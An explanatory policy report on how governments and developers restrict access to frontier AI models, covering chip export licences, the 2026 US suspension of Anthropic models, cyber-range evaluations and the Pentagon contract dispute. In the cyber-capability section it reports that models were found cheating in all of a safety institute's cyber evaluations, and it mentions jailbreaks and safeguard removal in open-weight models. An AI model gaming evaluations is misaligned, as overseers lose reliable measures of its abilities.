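# How governments control access to frontier AI models as strategic assets, and what this costs companies and users

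## Frontier models and the points at which a state can control them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, work through long problems and operate other programs for users. A few companies, most of them American, build them. Until recently, those companies decided largely on their own who could use their models and when. During 2026, governments began to take over some of these decisions, arguing that the models affect national power.

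In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts how a US government order made two models from the American developer Anthropic unavailable worldwide for 18 days that June. The order concerned foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. This was a spillover, a burden on people whom a control does not target. The episode raises the question of who bears the burden when a state controls a model that the public uses.

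### Models, weights and copies

"Frontier" describes how a model compares with its competitors, so any list of frontier models dates quickly. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in mid-May, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. That list was out of date less than four weeks later, when Anthropic launched a stronger model, Fable 5.

Lawmakers want a firmer definition, and most base it on the number of computing operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and the safety laws of California and New York set it ten times higher. These thresholds also become outdated as more models exceed them. Sexton cites the research group Epoch AI, which found at least 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025 and projected 239 above the California and New York threshold by 2030. A White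 House executive order of 2 June 2026 instead covers models above a classified threshold, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI. Outsiders can estimate whether a model falls under the European rule but can only guess whether it falls under the order.

Training a model gives the developer a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model. Most people who use the strongest models have only hosted access, which means they send requests to a provider, whose computers run the model and return the answers. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can refuse a request, close an account or switch the whole model off. A government that wants to control users of a hosted model can therefore give orders to the provider.

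With an open-weight model, nobody is in that position. The developer publishes the file for anyone to download, and each download is a complete working copy on someone else's machine. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copies, so such models "cannot be recalled" after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a little further training) or get round them with a jailbreak, a way of making a model do what its safeguards should block. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

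A state can control an open-weight model only before it is published. Open models also limit what a state gains by restricting closed ones, because a user who loses access to a hosted model can switch to a free substitute. The quality of that substitute is uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations put the performance gap between open and closed models at about 15 percent, while RUSI says the gap has narrowed sharply on hacking benchmarks but persists in the most difficult kinds of attack.

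### Six points of control

The oldest point of control is hardware. TRT World's *No longer a fable, not a myth either* describes the assumption behind this control, that a rival who cannot get the chips to train the best models will fall behind. The burden falls on data-centre operators and on chip makers, which must find out who is buying. Officials can count chips because they are physical objects, but smuggling continues. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Renting is harder to police. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad. A US rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to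 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, names the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur may now have to wait for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

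The weights are the next point of control. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying for the chips or the training, and a commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that China might reach advanced AI first through such espionage. The developer has to guard the weights, for example by keeping them on isolated machines and vetting every engineer with access. Some writers want the state to do more of this work. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of the leading laboratories is a national security responsibility and should not remain a private business decision.

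A state can also control when a model is released, again through the developer, which holds back the finished model while officials examine it. The June executive order provides for a nominally voluntary government preview before any trusted partner (an organisation that may use a restricted model ahead of the public) gets access. By October the administration had a fuller framework but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers as one of the unknowns. Companies had delayed releases on their own initiative long before this. For example, OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation.

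After a model is released, a state can control who may have an account. The developer has to check who is eligible, as does any cloud company that resells access and any employer that gives logins to staff. In a letter of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", so a Canadian engineer working in California would have lost access to her own employer's product. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. A provider that does not know its customers' nationalities can comply quickly only by shutting everyone out, because checking everyone's papers takes time.

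Another point of control is what a user may ask. Developers enforce this limit with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones they rate as dangerous. Classifiers can block legitimate users by mistake, because a harmless request and a dangerous one can be worded identically. A request to find the flaw in a hospital's login page, for example, may come from the hospital or from someone about to attack it. Concerns about this point of control set off the June suspension. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI*, the White House feared that users could jailbreak the two models, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were robust compared with those of other widely available models.

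The sixth point is the state's own use of a model, and here the company tries to set limits on the state. A developer might include a contract clause barring an agency from using its model for domestic surveillance of citizens, and the agency must then accept the clause, fight it or buy elsewhere. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, Anthropic became the first frontier company authorised to put its models on classified US networks in July 2025. It later had a dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

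How many companies and users a control burdens depends on where the state applies it. A rule on chips directly affects a few sellers and their large customers, while a rule on accounts or on what users may ask affects everyone with a login.

### What makes a thing a strategic asset

Politicians use the word "strategic" for nearly anything they want to protect. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give it a definite sense. They treat an asset's strategic level as the product of three factors:

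Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance means an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that firms and individual military organisations leave out of their own calculations, so they manage the asset badly from the nation's point of view. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which those effects are rivalrous between nations, not state ownership. The three factors multiply, so a low score on any one lowers the overall score. Basic medical research is important and firms underinvest in it, but it scores low because its benefits spread easily to other countries.

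Ding and Dafoe distinguish three forms of the externality. Some assets have such high barriers to entry that latecomers struggle even with state help, as China's aircraft engine makers have. Others, like nineteenth-century railways, spread gains so widely through the economy that no single investor can collect them. A third group depends on supplies that an enemy can cut off. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. AI shows all three features. Ding and Dafoe thought that the second was the most central to AI and that the third got disproportionate attention. They also warned that the aims conflict. If the United States denies China chip-making equipment, it gains leverage, but European and Japanese suppliers may pick up the lost sales and grow stronger.

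Their theory is about when a state *should* call something strategic, and states get this wrong. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who had begun to reduce American dependence on Japan. People paid for the restrictions even where the label was mistaken. To find out who pays, it is therefore better to define a strategic asset by how states act. A state treats something as a strategic asset when it protects it from theft, reserves early use for itself or its friends, or denies it to rivals. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, judge that advanced AI has crossed this line, from commercial software to technology that states view as a national asset.

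The definition leaves out three related policies. Consumer-safety regulation protects the public from a product, whoever the customer is. California's and New York's laws, for example, require developers to report incidents and publish risk assessments regardless of their users' nationality. A subsidy pays for more of a product to be made, and a state can grant one without restricting who uses the product. Nationalisation makes the state the owner. The US government's ten percent stake in the chip maker Intel is a partial example. The June order restricted whom Anthropic could serve but left the company in private hands.

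A safety review that delays release by a month for everyone is harder to classify. If officials only test the model for dangers during that month, the review is safety regulation under the definition above, because nobody gets to use the model early, no nationality is excluded, and the weights are no better protected from theft. Users still wait as long as they would under a strategic control. But the review becomes a strategic control if an intelligence agency or a favoured bank uses the model during that month to find holes in its own networks, because the state has then reserved early use.

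The American preview is hard to classify because, as RUSI objects, there is no public account of what the government's access involves. RUSI contrasts it with the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to a model but under powers set out in a published statute. Foreign governments also struggle to judge American motives. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a possible means of excluding China.

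### How an export licence works

The usual legal tool for denying something to rivals is export control, which requires government permission before goods, software or technology reach foreign recipients. An export licence grants that permission for a specific transaction. About 95 percent of exported items require no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*, but exporters must find out whether theirs do. They must look up the product on a control list, check the buyer against lists of restricted parties and research how the buyer intends to use it. Firms that turn out to need no licence therefore still bear some of the system's cost.

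A firm that does need a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department. The bureau's *Part 750* sets out the steps. Within nine days the bureau approves the application, says it intends to refuse, sends the application back or passes it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend an answer, and any that don't respond are treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time when the applicant is answering questions or officials are checking the foreign buyer. Approval may come with conditions. Before refusing, the bureau sends the applicant a letter giving its reasons, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to reply and can appeal a refusal. The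 bureau can revoke any licence without notice.

Whether an exporter gets a licence depends heavily on the presumption with which officials begin their review. Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would deny licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review but left the list of controlled goods unchanged. Exporters must now certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that safeguards against unauthorised remote use are in place, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The bureau said in a release that it made the change because controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

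The statute published by GovInfo bars the government from charging for an export license application, but applicants must wait for a decision, and how long they wait is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025. In fiscal 2023, the average was 38 days and the bureau approved 85 percent of applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Exporters report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents put their average wait above 180 days, and more than half said they had lost business because of delays.

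Both sets of figures may be right. The official average covers every kind of goods, while CSIS heard from only 31 firms, about two-thirds of them in semiconductors and most with China as a main market. Firms with a grievance were also more likely to answer. But AI controls apply to the trade in advanced semiconductors, so the slower figures are probably the better guide to it. Respondents also reported particularly long delays for deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States that the law treats as exports. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to officials just to learn an application's status. Nearly all of these companies had more than 500 employees and full-time export staff, whereas a start-up would face the same procedure without those resources.

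## Why governments came to see frontier models as strategic, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. A few weeks later Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". By June 2026 the same administration was deciding who could use one company's models. In the meantime, models had become much better at breaking into computers, which worried officials in London and Beijing as much as those in Washington.

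Officials and their advisers give four arguments for treating frontier models as strategic assets. Models can find and exploit flaws in software. They are useful to armies and intelligence services. A lead in AI may grow into a lead in science and industry. A country that supplies models can put pressure on the countries that depend on them. The public evidence is much better for the first argument, on hacking, than for the other three.

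### Finding and exploiting software flaws

The hacking argument is that governments should have a say in who gets the best model first, because whoever has it first can do great damage or prevent it. It assumes that frontier models can find flaws in software and use them to break in, with little or no human help. It also assumes that hospitals, power companies and ministries run software with many such flaws, which they can't fix quickly.

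In November 2026 Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months." China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, sees the same danger coming from America. In September he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

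Most of the public evidence on what models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them. AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges, gives a model initial access to one and records how far it gets on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

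Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily build a model that is excellent at writing software but poor at attacking it, and any control aimed at hacking will also affect ordinary programmers.

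AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and the two April models then exceeded that trend.

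AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, because the old ones had become too easy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path, so a model had to find mistakes that the builders didn't know they had made. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table lists them with earlier results, including those that Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes for a later version of Mythos Preview.

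| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
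| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts don't show whether the later Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones than the first, but the jump on Zero Energy is too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

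The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that a customer with the public version might not be able to break into a real company. But a test without safeguards is arguably the right one for a government, because a spy who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and a state agency may get a version that never had them.

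OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its top level, and AISI says that the Zero Energy results support this. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can attack many well-defended real systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluator Irregular, reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on exact success rates.

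Real attacks increased later than the test scores. In early November 2026 British officials were still seeing a surge in newly found flaws without a matching rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, using freely available hacking software and either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Limits on the newest hosted models would not have affected the attacks that used open models. But criminals and amateurs also misuse hosted models. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic said two of the group's members were undergraduates in Hunan.

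Restricting models on these grounds also hinders defenders, who need them as much as attackers do. A supplier of hospital software that can't use the best model may miss flaws that an attacker with that model will find. If a government keeps the model from everyone, the flaws remain unfixed. Horne credits AI with helping companies to find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the Five Eyes agencies urged leaders to start "using AI deliberately to strengthen defense".

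Governments can reply that it matters who gets the model first. Defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, argues Dave Chismon of the NCSC, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). If he is right, releasing a model to everyone on the same day favours attackers, and giving defenders a head start would correct this. More than 100 companies similarly warned in an August letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell the models that defenders would use. The argument supports a short head start but is weak grounds for denying access for long. It also does not help overlooked defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains code that thousands of companies use.

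### Armies, spies and cryptography

Armies and intelligence services spend much of their time reading, translating, planning and writing software, and frontier models can do all of these things. A country loses some of its advantage when a rival's services improve. A government that accepts both points will want the best models for its own services and will want to keep them from its rival's.

According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the Pentagon has insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", which led to a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Chen warned that AI tools for collecting data and profiling people could help foreign spies gather state and commercial secrets, according to Sizov (2026, in Ukrainian). Chen did not mention China's own operations. Leaked documents appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing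 attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, possibly with AI.

Armies don't publish their test results, so outsiders must judge this argument on less evidence than the one about hacking. The best public example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards body.

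The companies told the US government before they told the public, and they consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government urged organisations to move to the new standards faster. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed that call the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI released their own joint statement three days later, and they are still withholding their methods and the exact timeline of their discoveries. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published details of two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in actual use.

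An unpublished weakness in widely used cryptography is valuable to an intelligence service because it may let the service read traffic that others believe is safe. The weakness becomes less valuable as they change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI present their talks with officials as a way of giving defenders time, and they don't suggest that any agency will exploit the weaknesses. Still, the US government knew about the weaknesses before the public did, and officials helped decide how long to keep them unpublished, a decision in which a foreign bank relying on the same mathematics had no part.

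Frontier models are harder to contain than nuclear material, although people who want strict controls sometimes compare the two. Uranium is hard to produce, and a state that gives some away has less of it, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Knowledge is even harder to contain, because other researchers can reach the same result independently. The two companies acknowledge this in their statement ("American labs are not the only research labs") and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

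Defenders of the comparison can answer that closed models can't be copied freely in practice, because their developers guard the weights and a thief would still need many chips to run the model at scale. This is true as long as nobody steals or publishes the weights. But it mainly supports better security at the laboratories and examining a model before its weights become public. It gives much less support to checking the nationality of people who use a hosted model.

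### Whether a lead in AI compounds

The economic argument is that AI raises productivity across many industries and sciences, including AI research itself. The country with the best model could therefore use it to build the next one sooner, and a small lead today would grow into a large lead in wealth and power. A state would then have good reason to protect its lead early.

Trump's order of January 2025 ties AI dominance to "economic competitiveness" and "national security". Chen wrote that AI "must be treated as a strategic industry" because it generates strong spillovers and drives development in other fields (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 applies this idea to six areas, from scientific research and manufacturing to public services. The plan mostly aims to spread AI through the economy, which a country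 can do without having the best model.

AISI has found that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones at hacking, whereas they should fall further behind if leads compounded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding the earliest closed model that performs about as well as an open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates. The best open model in the tests, GLM-5.2 from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, are both Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of America's lead over China. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude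 model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Rivals who catch up within months are the strongest objection to the whole policy of denial, since a government that blocks access gains only those months. But a gap that is shorter in time isn't necessarily smaller in capability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, a lead of *g* months means that the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

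2^(*g*/*d*)

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the old gap of six to ten months amounts to a lead of 2.4 to 4.4 times, and the new gap to a lead of 1.8 to 2.8 times, so the lead has shrunk. But AISI also reports that progress has been speeding up. If the doubling time had fallen to three months, a gap of four to seven months would amount to a lead of 2.5 to 5 times, slightly more than before. This calculation is too rough to show that the lead is growing, because AISI measured the gap and the doubling time in different ways. It does show why being only a few months behind can be less reassuring than it sounds.

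AISI warns against assuming that open models will reproduce the April jump on the usual schedule. If they did, they would match the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found in a preliminary test that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. All these comparisons cover only cyber skills, and AISI says they can't be extended to other abilities. They also exclude unreleased models, such as those that found the December weaknesses in cryptography, so the true gap between the best American model and the best open one is probably larger than the published gap.

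The value of a few months' lead depends on how people use it. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to the new cryptographic standards to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. That would be fast enough to matter if rivals are half a year behind. But a half-year lead looks like a weak way to preserve economic leadership for a decade, and the evidence on hacking does not suggest that the lead grows by itself.

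### Supply as leverage

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took a different lesson from the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. He compared access to the best American models with China's control of magnets and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. Each is a "chokepoint" that a government can open or close. The argument is that only a few companies can supply the best models, businesses and ministries abroad come to depend on them, and the supplier's government can order those companies to stop supplying them. This would give that government power over the dependent countries even if it never issued such an order.

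The US order covered foreign nationals everywhere, which showed how broad a cut-off could be. In September Chen criticised the strategy behind it, warning that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to control technology, "monopolise" industry standards and build closed systems, as Sizov reports. Chen described AI as an "international public good" and called for using it to help poorer countries catch up. Analysts also see a strategy in China's open models, which spread Chinese technology and may influence technical standards. These models give China weaker leverage, because nobody can switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded.

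Using a chokepoint also encourages others to find a way round it. Froman expects that some countries will choose AI "sovereignty over serfdom", even if their own models or the open Chinese ones are worse. This would undermine another American aim, that allies build on American technology. One counterargument is that most customers will stay because switching is costly and the alternatives are weaker. That may be true of companies that need the strongest available model, but it is less convincing for a company that uses AI to summarise documents, since a slightly older model can do that.

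This argument is also in tension with the other three. A government gains leverage only if foreigners use its models, but denial requires keeping the models away from them. Officials who make both arguments need to decide which foreigners they want as customers, and the June 2026 order did not distinguish between foreigners.

### Why Washington changed course in spring 2026

The administration initially opposed AI rules because it believed they would slow American companies and benefit China. The hacking results of April 2026 weakened this reasoning by making a speculative danger practical. Two companies had shown large jumps in hacking ability that month, so officials could not treat the matter as one firm's problem, and the government's own systems were among those at risk.

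The executive order of 2 June fits this explanation well. It covers models above a classified threshold of hacking ability, whoever makes them. The administration might have written a broader test if it had become concerned about AI safety in general, and it would not have needed one that other companies' models could also meet if it had wanted only to punish Anthropic. The Five Eyes alert came later in June, so it can't explain the order, although the agencies may well have given similar warnings in private.

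The reasons for the action against Anthropic ten days later are less clear. Froman reports that some observers blame the dispute with the Pentagon and others a specific security scare, and both may have played a part. He also notes that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials who wanted to act quickly had to adapt powers intended for other purposes, such as export controls. The administration had resisted regulation, which helped leave it with few milder ways to intervene.

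The administration wanted American companies to win in both 2025 and 2026, but its view of frontier models changed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network without human help, and the administration no longer saw models with that ability as just products for American firms to sell to as many people as possible. Froman concluded that the government, not the companies, would now decide whether a model was too dangerous to use.

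## Companies' own access limits and the Pentagon dispute, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were turning customers away before any government told them whom to serve. Each publishes a list of the countries it serves, and neither includes China. Anthropic attributes its exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", so a country's absence does not necessarily mean that Anthropic considers it hostile. Such limits can also help rivals. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

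### The ownership test

A Chinese group can easily get round a list of unsupported countries by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic tried to close this route with a rule announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses any organisation whose owners put it under the control of a place Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates, including any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies with headquarters in such places. The Decoder names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as places the rule covers.

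Under this test, a Singapore software firm loses access if a Chinese group owns 60 percent of it, even if all its staff are Singaporean. A Chinese engineer at a Californian company keeps her access, because the rule concerns a business's ownership, not its staff. The US order of June 2026 was based on nationality instead. A firm with a 30 percent Chinese owner is a harder case, because Anthropic gave majority ownership only as one example of control, and a large minority owner can sometimes control a company. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it would find out who owns its customers.

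Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It feared that Chinese-owned subsidiaries would use Claude to build tools for the military or for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Security was not its only concern, as it also mentioned competition with American and allied technology companies. An executive said the rule cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Semafor called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, although OpenAI's products were already unavailable there and only the ownership test was new.

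### Vetted users for hacking models

Anthropic set a much tighter limit on Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking results alarmed officials in April 2026. It kept the model from the public and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners, and reported that roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get access. On 2 June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 already in the programme (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

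Anthropic chose the members, and its published criterion was the damage an attack on a member's code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list in the announcement. The June group added more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, many of them suppliers whose code other organisations rely on.

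This criterion makes sense when only a couple of hundred places are available, because fixing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But a regional hospital is unlikely to qualify and must wait for its suppliers to find and fix the flaws. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. It said it could not yet release the model generally because, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse.

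By Anthropic's count, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. The bottleneck then became checking and reporting the flaws and getting them fixed. If that is right, adding people who can fix flaws does more good than adding members who only find more, and Anthropic said it would shift its support in that direction.

OpenAI instead took applications for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work that it began offering in April 2026 through a tiered programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants must complete a form accurately, identify themselves, describe their professional use and answer further questions before and after they get access. The contract also requires a customer to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that arise from use of the customer's credentials in breach of the programme's rules, without the usual limits on the customer's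 liability. A three-person security consultancy might decide that this risk is too great, though a large bank can probably carry it.

Governments also had to apply for OpenAI's programme. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington and briefed state governments and the Five Eyes allies. A source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. But OpenAI exempts public bodies from the liability clause where they cannot legally accept it, and it has a separate government tier with additional terms. At the end of April, it promised to extend the programme to governments "at every level", including public health systems and local infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government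 Agencies*.

Briefing the Five Eyes did not in itself give them access. However, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to Britain's AISI and to CAISI, its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, so that they could evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before any outsider got Mythos Preview and later gave government partners access. In both programmes, the company still decided who got access. The US government gained a say in choosing partners only later, through its review of models before release.

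### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

Anthropic also limited what the US military could do with Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the resulting dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

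These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The limits didn't worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

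Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

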